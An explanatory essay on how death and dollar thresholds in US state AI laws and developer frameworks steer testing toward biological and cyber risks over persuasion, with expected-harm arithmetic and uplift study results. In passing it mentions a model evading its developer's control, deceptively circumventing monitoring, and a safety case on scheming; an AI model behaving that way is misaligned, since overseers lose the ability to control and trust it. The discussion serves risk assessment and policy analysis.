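# How Death Counts and Dollar Losses Shape Testing Priorities for Biological, Cyber and Persuasion Risks from AI

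## Death and dollar thresholds, and the risks they are applied to

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. A tester might ask a model to correct errors in a laboratory protocol for growing a virus, give it a mock company network to break into, or have it argue with volunteers and measure how far their opinions move. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these evaluations during development and before release. Several of them have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards, and use the evaluations to check whether a model has reached one.

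No company tests for everything. Before anyone runs a test, judgements about how bad a harm could be influence how much testing effort (money, staff, evaluations and expert time) each subject gets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For each area, staff must write a threat model (an account of who could cause the harm and by what steps), set thresholds, build or adopt evaluations, and repeat the measurements for each covered release. Because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, OpenAI gives biological evaluations priority and uses their results as indicators for both. Meta, in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, explains that it concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological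 weapons "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks".

Developers sort the harms they assess into separate classes called risk domains, four of which matter here. Biological misuse is the use of a model to make or spread a pathogen or toxin, and people naturally count its harm in deaths. Cyber attacks range from theft to the sabotage of power grids, and their victims usually report the harm in dollars. Persuasion ranges from one conversation that changes a voter's mind to an influence operation, which is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shape public opinion, debate or decisions. Concentration of power means that a small group gains control over a state, economy or society that others can no longer check. Neither deaths nor dollars fit these last two domains well, because a rigged public debate or a quiet seizure of power can do great damage without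 injuring anyone or breaking anything.

### Four definitions with numbers

Lawmakers who want to single out the worst harms have mostly used two kinds of cutoff. A casualty threshold is a number of people killed or seriously injured, and a monetary threshold is a monetary value of damage or loss.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The bill, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident.

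New York's legislators began with a higher threshold. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act they passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to either replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor settled on a compromise that adopted much of the Californian wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the amendments as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to New York Insurance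 Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has a casualty threshold of more than 50 and no longer bans deployment. The casualty threshold was halved in a negotiation over matching California's law, and MultiState's account mentions no new estimate of how many deaths make a catastrophe.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. A separate Illinois bill instead set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and applied the $1 billion threshold to "rights in money" as well as property.

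OpenAI sets a much higher bar. A footnote in its framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | Limits on the kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | Three listed routes |
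| New York RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | The same three routes |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | The same three routes |
| OpenAI, version of April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No such condition | None in the definition itself |

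OpenAI's threshold, read as low as its wording allows, is 2,000 people and $200 billion, which is 40 times the state laws' threshold for casualties and 200 times their threshold for money. OpenAI says it set the threshold there so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many harms below that level.

OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to help choose which capabilities to track. Severity is one of five criteria. The others are that the harm has a plausible causal path, that evaluators can measure the capability, that the harm is new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and that it is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The states use their definitions to determine which risks developers must document. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a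 framework describing how it assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, and must summarise those assessments when it releases a new model. The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law lets the company choose its tests and does not require it to assess harms outside the definition.

### How the parts of a definition work

A harm has to meet either the casualty threshold or the monetary threshold in full. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither, although most people would think it worse than one that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody. A serious injury counts the same as a death toward the casualty threshold.

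Pairing a casualty threshold with a dollar threshold also implies a rough exchange rate between them. The state laws' thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people imply $20 million per casualty. OpenAI's vaguer wording allows anything from about $22 million ($200 billion and 9,000 people) to $450 million ($900 billion and 2,000 people). None of the drafters stated such a rate, and these figures don't represent anyone's considered value of a life. But the thresholds do determine how large a purely financial harm must be to rank with a deadly one.

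The single-incident condition requires the deaths or losses to arise from one event. If a model helps someone release a toxin that kills 60 people, the harm meets the threshold. If it helps 60 poisoners in 60 towns kill one person each, the total is the same but no single case meets the threshold. California's wording is ambiguous, and the condition could apply only to property damage. Goodwin reads it as covering casualties too, which makes better sense because the list of routes to harm is attached to the same phrase. The legislature did not define "incident", so a court might treat a month-long automated theft from a million bank accounts as one incident or as a million. The condition is even harder to apply to an influence operation, which works through many small nudges over months and may have no single moment when the harm happens.

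Whether an incident meets a dollar threshold can also depend on how much of the loss is property damage and how much is wider economic loss. All three states define property as "tangible or intangible", which plausibly includes data and trade secrets as well as buildings. All three exclude falls in the value of equity, so a $5 billion drop in a company's share value after a breach would not count as damage. The statutes do not mention lost sales, cancelled operations or idle staff, so it is less clear whether these count. Suppose an attack on a hospital chain costs $3 billion, of which $600 million is ruined equipment and destroyed records and the rest is interrupted work. If a court accepted only the $600 million as property damage, the counted share, meaning the fraction of a harm that a given unit records, would be 20 per cent, and the attack would fall below the threshold. Under OpenAI's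 "economic damage" the counted share would be 100 per cent, but $3 billion is far below that company's threshold.

The "materially contribute" standard in the enacted laws is fairly low, since the model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even the main one. The separate Illinois bill set a stricter test, a risk that the developer's conduct "will result in" the casualties or damage. But the enacted laws narrow their scope by excluding risks from information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). This exclusion roughly corresponds to what evaluators call uplift, which is how much a model increases an actor's chance of success or the harm they cause, compared with the actor's other tools. A model that recites a public textbook gives little uplift, while one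 that finds the mistake in a novice's experiment may give a lot.

### The closed list of routes

A harm can pass every one of these conditions and still fall outside the state laws, because the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists them:

- giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
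- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyber attack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion is not on the list. If a government used a model to run a hate campaign against a minority and the resulting riots killed 500 people, the deaths would be ten times the casualty threshold. The campaign would still match none of the routes, because it involves no weapon of the listed kinds, humans direct it throughout, and the model obeys them. The list excludes it, not the drafters' choice to count deaths and dollars, so adding a third threshold for votes or public trust would not change the result. Goodwin draws the same boundary more generally, contrasting the law's focus on catastrophic risk with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

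The one partial exception is theft "by false pretense", which is on the list. A model that, unsupervised, deceived people into handing over more than $1 billion might therefore qualify. The persuasion would count only because it took people's money, not because it distorted their beliefs.

The list also treats the countable domains unequally. Helping a human is enough for weapons, but in a cyber attack the model must act without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a $5 billion attack in which a criminal gang closely directs the model falls outside the definition. This seems at odds with the legislature's own findings, which name AI-enabled hacking among the dangers from malicious use. Concentration of power has no route of its own, and the laws separately exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, one place where such a concentration could happen.

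Legislators wrote some triggers that don't require many casualties or large losses. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control over a model that injures even one person. It also includes a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke them, even if no one is injured. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the list still apply.

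### Definitions without numbers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" without a death or dollar threshold. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but this threshold measures the model rather than the harm. Damage to an election can fall under the definition without being converted into deaths or dollars, and the EU's Code of Practice for these models accordingly names harmful manipulation (AI-enabled distortion of beliefs or behaviour at scale or in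 high-stakes settings) as a risk to assess. However, careful readers can disagree about whether an effect is "significant", and no count can settle the disagreement.

Google DeepMind has also left its central term, "severe harm", undefined. In 2025 the company published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six external reviewers reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the argument gave examples of severe harm, including persuasion, self-proliferation and cyber offence, but did not define it. In another paper, the company had deliberately left the threshold unspecified. It placed an ordinary fatal car crash below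 the threshold and human extinction above it, and left society to decide where between them the line should fall.

The reviewers replied that, without a consensus in society, the company had to state what scale of harm its argument covered. To continue, they set a threshold themselves. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, which uses 50 people or $1 billion in property damage, and Britain's National Protective Security Authority, whose "severe" level is 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic impact. They settled on a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Harm from persuasion, one of the company's own examples, would now count only if it could be measured in deaths, injuries or money.

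The reviewers' monetary threshold excludes one of their own examples of severe harm. To show that such harm does not require great stealth, they offered two "especially clear" precedents. One was the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The other was a bad code release in 2012 that lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes, less than half of the reviewers' threshold.

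The missing number also affects testing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the wording of developers' cyber thresholds and finds that OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional expected harm (attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success) the model would cause at severe scale. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Evaluators can check the first kind of threshold with a test of hacking skill, but for the second they must also estimate the damage and decide how much is severe. The paper also reports that Anthropic has no cyber threshold but still runs cyber evaluations.

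## How a unit of harm becomes a testing priority

A figure such as 50 deaths or $1 billion affects which tests a company runs indirectly, through successive choices by legislators, policy staff and evaluators. When a harm occurs or is foreseen, someone measures part of it in a unit such as deaths or dollars and compares that part with a cutoff. A developer then includes the risk domains that could pass the cutoff in its framework, and evaluators build tests for those domains. Real decisions are messier than this (OpenAI, for one, also asks whether evaluators can measure the capability at all), but the outline shows where information about a harm disappears.

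### What disappears between a harm and a test

Suppose people running an influence operation use a model to convince residents of a river town that a flood warning is a hoax. Thirty people stay and drown, and the water ruins $80 million of vehicles and equipment that their owners would otherwise have moved. For years, fewer people in the region obey emergency warnings.

A count of deaths includes the 30 drownings, and a count of dollar losses includes the ruined property, but neither includes the distrust. If that distrust leads to more deaths in a later flood, a coroner will probably attribute them to the water rather than the campaign.

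The cutoff then discards most of the information in the death count or dollar figure. Under the state laws' thresholds, an event with 30 deaths and $80 million in losses is treated the same as one with a single death and $1,000 in losses, because both fall below the thresholds. Events that kill 51 people and 5 million people are also treated the same, because both are above them.

Frameworks cover whole domains rather than single events, so policy staff have to judge whether any influence operation could plausibly pass the cutoff, and they can easily overlook how likely that is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. This habit favours a domain with one conceivable route to thousands of deaths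 over one that does moderate damage every year.

The tests measure what a model can do, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a common proxy for risk. A persuasion test might show that a model can talk volunteers out of a belief, but not how many groups would try this before a flood or how many residents would see the messages. A domain that gets no tests also produces little new evidence, which makes it harder to argue at the next revision that the framework should include it.

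Developers don't yet have a good way to avoid these losses. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that existing practice cannot support comparisons of risk across domains or decisions about where evaluation resources should go. Their own paper has a similar gap, since it names large-scale manipulation among the catastrophic risks AI could worsen but analyzes only cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and part of the problem of losing control of AI systems.

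### Expected harm

Expected harm restores the likelihood and size that a cutoff discards. For one type of attack over one year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

If criminals attempt 200 attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year. Suppose a model raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8 per cent. Expected harm rises to $48 million, an uplift of $28 million. More attempts alone would have added $10 million, and a higher success rate alone $12 million. The other $6 million arises because the additional attempts also succeed more often.

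The chance of success is usually a product as well, because an attacker has to complete several stages in a row. If each of four stages succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. A model that raises the success rate of one stage to 80 per cent raises the total to 10 per cent.

Koessler and colleagues argue for using estimates like these to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might allow a model to raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by at most a given number of percentage points. They argue that a company that measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or expected dollars, can hold both to the same level and allocate its safety effort consistently. A company that sets capability thresholds without such estimates may unintentionally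 tolerate far more risk in one domain than in another. They also argue that setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites them as recommending expected harm as the "natural currency" for misuse thresholds. But they treat an expected value as only one possible form of risk threshold, and note that regulators in other industries more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a company facing a limit on estimated risk has a reason to produce low estimates.

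### Six steps from scenario to estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn the formula into a procedure:

1. Choose scenarios. The modellers combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations for cyber attacks, and keep a small set that is plausible and representative.
2. Build a model of each scenario from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing each stage, and the damage per success.
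3. Estimate the baseline risk without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of a model's ability. The modellers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because studies with human participants cost more and go out of date quickly.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts answer questions such as: if this is the hardest coding task a model can solve, how likely is a crime group with access to it to develop this type of malware?
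6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times over, which yields statements such as "an X per cent chance that annual damage exceeds $Y".

Researchers choose the unit of harm in the first step, before they estimate anything. Murray and colleagues write that the choice of risk domain can guide what type of harm to use and how to measure it, and for cyber attacks they chose economic damage in US dollars. If a patient died because a hospital's systems were down, the death would then affect the result only if someone assigned it a dollar value.

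Building one risk model this way can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the domain. For the companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift in one scenario, and the researchers tried using language models in place of experts to produce estimates at scale. There is some evidence that expert review catches errors. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, the reviewer objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past incidents to compare against.

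Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyber attacks. They believe it would also work for biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. For persuasion, the doubt is whether the harm can be measured. They make no claim about diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. A campaign that wears down public trust over several years is arguably closer to those risks than to a ransomware attack.

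For biological risks, the method probably underestimates total harm when rare, enormous events account for much of it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

They also think assessment effort should go where a result could most change the estimate of a risk. A huge risk that no affordable test could clarify may therefore deserve less testing than a smaller one that a single study could settle, so even a perfect ranking of domains by harm would not fully determine testing priorities.

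### The counted share

The formula says nothing about how much of a harm its unit captures. Adding the counted share as a fourth term makes this explicit:

recorded expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success × counted share

The counted share lies between 0 and 1, and on some established scales it is zero for whole classes of harm. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale that the International Electrotechnical Commission uses for electronic safety systems. Its categories are "catastrophic" for several deaths, "critical" for one death, "marginal" for major injuries and "negligible" for minor injuries. None of them covers a purely financial or political harm.

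Using a common unit leads to consistent spending only if the unit captures a similar share of the harm in every domain. Suppose dollar losses capture 90 per cent of the harm from cyber attacks but 10 per cent of the harm from persuasion. A company that limits each to $1 billion of measured harm would then tolerate about $1.1 billion of actual harm from cyber attacks and $10 billion from persuasion.

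Nobody can directly measure what share of a harm a unit counts, because that would require another unit that captures all of the harm. Analysts can still work out how low that share would have to be before a ranking changed.

### An illustrative comparison of three domains

The figures below are hypothetical and serve only to show how the choice of measure changes the order.

| | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
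|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | Continuous |
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 10 | None recorded |
| Cost if it happens | $50 billion | $5 billion | $200 million a year |
| Other effects | None included | None included | One-point shift in votes |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| **Expected dollars per year** | $50 million | $1 billion | $200 million |
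| **Yearly chance that one incident passes an SB 53 threshold** | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 |

Biology ranks first by expected deaths, followed by cyber and then persuasion. Cyber ranks first by expected dollar losses, followed by persuasion and then biology. Cyber also ranks first by the chance of passing one of California's thresholds, with biology second and persuasion last. This last ranking assumes that the biological and cyber incidents each match one of the law's listed routes and that the whole cyber loss counts as property damage. If a court counted only a fifth of that loss, cyber's chance of passing a threshold would fall to zero.

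None of the three measures ranks persuasion first or counts the shift in votes. But if $200 million were less than a fifth of the true harm from persuasion, and dollars captured all the harm in the other two domains, persuasion would have the largest expected harm.

### Separating the causes of the tilt

Changing one feature of the comparison at a time shows how much each contributes.

The choice of unit matters most for how biology and cyber rank against each other. Without a monetary threshold, the cyber attack would have no chance of passing, because it kills only ten people. Combining deaths and dollars into one total requires a price per death. Above about $9.7 million, biology ranks first, and below that cyber does. At the $20 million per casualty that the state thresholds imply, the totals are $2.05 billion for biology, $1.04 billion for cyber and $200 million for persuasion. *Harmonizing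 AI Safety Thresholds* avoids choosing a price by measuring cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, but then the formula alone cannot rank the two domains.

A higher cutoff shifts priority towards biological risks. The lowest reading of OpenAI's definition sets the cutoff at 2,000 people or $200 billion. The biological incident still has a 0.001 chance of qualifying, but the $5 billion cyber attack, which is the most likely catastrophe under California's definition, never qualifies.

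The single-incident condition works against harms that arrive in small pieces. If the cyber loss came from 50 separate attacks of $100 million each, expected dollars would stay at $1 billion, while the chance of passing would drop from 0.2 to zero. For persuasion, removing the condition makes no difference by itself, because $200 million a year is still below $1 billion. Nor does lowering the monetary threshold to $100 million, if no single event costs that much. With both changes, persuasion would pass every year, cyber one year in five and biology one year in a thousand, which reverses the ranking by expected deaths. (The law's list of routes would still exclude persuasion.)

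The ranking also depends on whether losses are measured as annual averages or worst cases, even when the unit is the same. Biology ranks last by average annual dollar losses but first by worst-case losses, at $50 billion, followed by cyber at $5 billion and persuasion at $200 million.

Prioritizing the risk with the worst case can be reasonable. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 100,000 deaths has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths a year, but many safety regulators don't consider the two equivalent. They set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an event killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The hypothetical biological risk is 1,000 times likelier than the loosest of these limits allows, and would kill 100 times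 as many people. A developer that prioritizes biology for this reason is following ordinary safety practice, even though biology ranks last in expected dollar losses.

### Putting unlike harms on one scale

Commensuration is sociologists' term for comparing different things by a common metric. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) reviews research on the practice and takes this definition from a 1998 article that Espeland co-wrote. Mennicken and Espeland stress that a political judgement about what to measure comes before any number, and that the number can then hide the judgement. Development statistics for African countries, for example, are often arbitrary and full of errors, yet they look precise and are used to help allocate scarce resources. The $200 million figure for persuasion could mislead in the same way, because in a column next to $1 billion it looks like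 a measure of the whole harm, though it covers only the part that has a price.

Trainor, writing about environmental policy, observes that values expressed in economic terms carry political weight and often become the criterion for the decision, officially or in practice. People who want a hard-to-price harm taken seriously can accept a dollar figure that captures little of it, or reject any figure and risk having the harm left out of the comparison.

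Refusing to convert a loss into a common unit sometimes works. Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* describes how a small Native American tribe and a group of disaffected analysts stopped the Orme Dam in the American Southwest, which the US Bureau of Reclamation strongly favoured. McCool's review of the book quotes Espeland on the distortions that come from trying to "commensurate the incommensurable". But the tribe was organised and had a visible stake in one decision, whereas the people whom an influence operation would mislead may not know that anyone is deciding whether to test for it.

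Regulators can also limit the probability of a harm without measuring its size. Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power without adequate precautions. The framework can cover all three risks because none of these limits requires a count of deaths or dollars. But without a common scale, it is hard to explain why the limit for concentration of power should be 100 times looser than the limit for biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues say that their figures do not represent an overall prioritisation.

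A good defence of common scales is that they make neglect visible. As Mennicken and Espeland point out, people often use numbers to hold the powerful to account and to expose inequality. Campaigners who spoke of the richest 1 per cent used a statistic to make the distribution of wealth a public issue. In the mid-1960s, American social scientists who thought that gross national product left out too much of life started the social indicators movement. It developed measures of quality of life and well-being that international organisations now use widely.

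The hypothetical comparison shows how this could work for AI. If a company publishes a figure of $200 million for the harm from persuasion, it has to answer the objection that dollars may measure less than a fifth of that harm. Critics have little to check if the company says only that persuasion is "not severe enough" to test. Koessler and colleagues make the related point that companies already make hard moral choices implicitly, such as how much a life is worth, whenever they release a model.

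The defence works only if someone produces the rival measure. Mennicken and Espeland note that the methods behind official figures are often invisible, so citizens have to guess what the compilers left out. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies may want to begin with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths. They add that harder-to-measure harms, such as disinformation and societal disruption, should not be neglected, but will take more effort because suitable metrics do not yet exist. If a company waits for those metrics before testing for these harms, it will meanwhile test only the domains that already have metrics.

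## Biological misuse and the count of deaths

A count of deaths captures much of the harm from a biological attack, because pathogens do their damage by making people ill. A contagious agent also keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped, so a single release can kill many people and satisfy the single-incident condition in the state laws.

The deaths are also comparatively easy to trace to an event. Laboratories can identify the pathogen, and investigators can often follow the cases back to a common source, which nobody can do for a shift in public opinion. It is harder to decide how much of the harm to blame on an AI model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its February 2026 risk report that the answer would depend on how much the model had helped the attacker and on what the attacker would have done without it.

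Rare worst cases account for most of the expected deaths per year. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance each year of an attack that kills five people, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of one that kills a million. The small attack contributes half an expected death a year and the large one contributes 100. An analyst could be wrong about the small attack by a factor of ten and barely change the total.

Anthropic concentrates on biological agents with pandemic potential because an attack could be so severe that the expected harm would be substantial even if few people tried one. It gives chemical weapons lower priority because attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophic number of deaths, and the first ones would give defenders a chance to react.

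### Three events in deaths and dollars

Past attacks look nothing like these worst cases. Anthropic describes them as rare, with limited casualties.

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. By the FBI's count, five people died and 17 fell ill. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) estimated in *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks* that cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million, and an FBI document that the Washington Post reported in 2005 put the total damage above $1 billion. Even if all 17 illnesses count as serious injuries, the total of 22 casualties is less than half of what the state laws require. The attack might meet the monetary threshold, but only if a court accepted the wider damage total, because the clean-up (the part closest to property damage) cost about a third of the required sum. A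 court might also treat the attack as two incidents, because the letters went out in two batches some weeks apart.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, released the chemical nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people by the usual count, severely injured about 50, and sent thousands to hospital. It would pass the casualty threshold only because a serious injury counts the same as a death. The sect had earlier tried to spread biological agents, but harmed nobody as far as investigators could establish. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and judged the biological programme a failure. The programme scores zero in a count of deaths, although the sect had money, trained scientists and the intent to kill. Evaluators worry about this kind of group, which better advice might have helped.

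Developers use COVID-19 as a yardstick, although it was not an attack. Anthropic quotes estimates of 7 million to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost global output by 2024, which Glennerster, Snyder and Tan collected in 2023. It also quotes an Institute for Progress estimate of about $16 trillion in harm to the United States alone. The US figure is higher than the global one because it includes a dollar value for lives and health.

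| | Anthrax letters | Tokyo subway | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 13 | 7–13 million |
| Economic cost | Over $1 billion | No agreed total | $13.8 trillion in lost output |
| Cost per death | Over $200 million | – | About $1–2 million |
| Size against the state casualty threshold | Below | Just above, through injuries | At least 140,000 times |
| Size against the state monetary threshold | Above only on the widest count | Unclear | About 13,800 times |

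The cost per death was more than 100 times higher for the letters than for the pandemic. Compared with a death count, a dollar count therefore gives more weight to small attacks that contaminate expensive buildings and less to pandemics. The monetary threshold is most useful for attacks that kill few or no people. An attack that killed only livestock could still pass it, because the animals are property.

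### An expected number that nobody has produced

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats casualties as the natural unit for biological risk and does not convert them into dollars, because people can reasonably dispute the conversion rate.

The paper models an attack as six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of completing each one. Good advice may therefore matter less than it seems. Suppose planning succeeds half the time, three physical stages each succeed one time in ten, and the other two stages always succeed. The attempt then succeeds once in 2,000. A model that gives flawless planning advice raises this to once in 1,000, while one that lifts a single physical stage to 50 per cent raises it to once in 400.

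The authors warn against taking too much comfort from the hard stages. An attacker may have several ways to complete some of them, and if three independent routes each have a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent. Design software and laboratory automation are also weakening the physical barriers.

The authors stop the calculation there, without assigning a value to the number of attempts per year or the deaths per attack. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the authors put the modern base rate of success at effectively zero. Experts have to estimate how a hypothetical attacker would fare, with no record to check their estimates against. The authors therefore only specify what a minimum threshold in biology would require. A model would reach it once expert estimates showed that the model had raised the chance of success by some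 agreed factor, such as two, with the gain concentrated at the hard physical stages. They found no evaluation that covers the whole chain, still leaves room for higher scores, and is accepted across companies.

Biological misuse can therefore rank first by deaths without anyone estimating how many deaths to expect. Anthropic argues that even a modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority, but gives no figure for the risk. This argument is hard to refute with evidence. If a pandemic would kill 7 million people, an extra 1 in 70,000 chance of one each year adds 100 expected deaths a year, and no test of a model could distinguish that chance from zero.

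### How much help is too much

Developers have defined capability thresholds at two levels, one for models that help novices with known weapons and one for models that help experts with new ones.

| Developer | Novice level | Expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replacing scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a new weapon |
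| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that lets novices create known threats | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the full engineering cycle without people |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | None published |

The novice thresholds are similar, and none specifies a number of deaths. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the figures in laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. Its expert-level benchmark is a weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, whose death toll is at least 140,000 times the state laws' threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also aims its specification at mass-casualty attacks, and acknowledges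 that this would miss much smaller attacks that the statutes cover.

Anthropic has also changed its expert threshold. Until spring 2026, the threshold referred to significant help for expert-backed teams, with potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In April, the company conceded that, at face value, Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave significant help. It called this reading too literal because it did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and revised the threshold in May. The new threshold requires less potential damage but more ability, since the model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Whether a model had crossed the threshold depended much more on how the company defined help than on the amount of harm.

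### Trials with novices

Researchers can partly test the novice threshold by experiment. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

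The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, and so few participants succeeded that the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

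The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not making full use of them.

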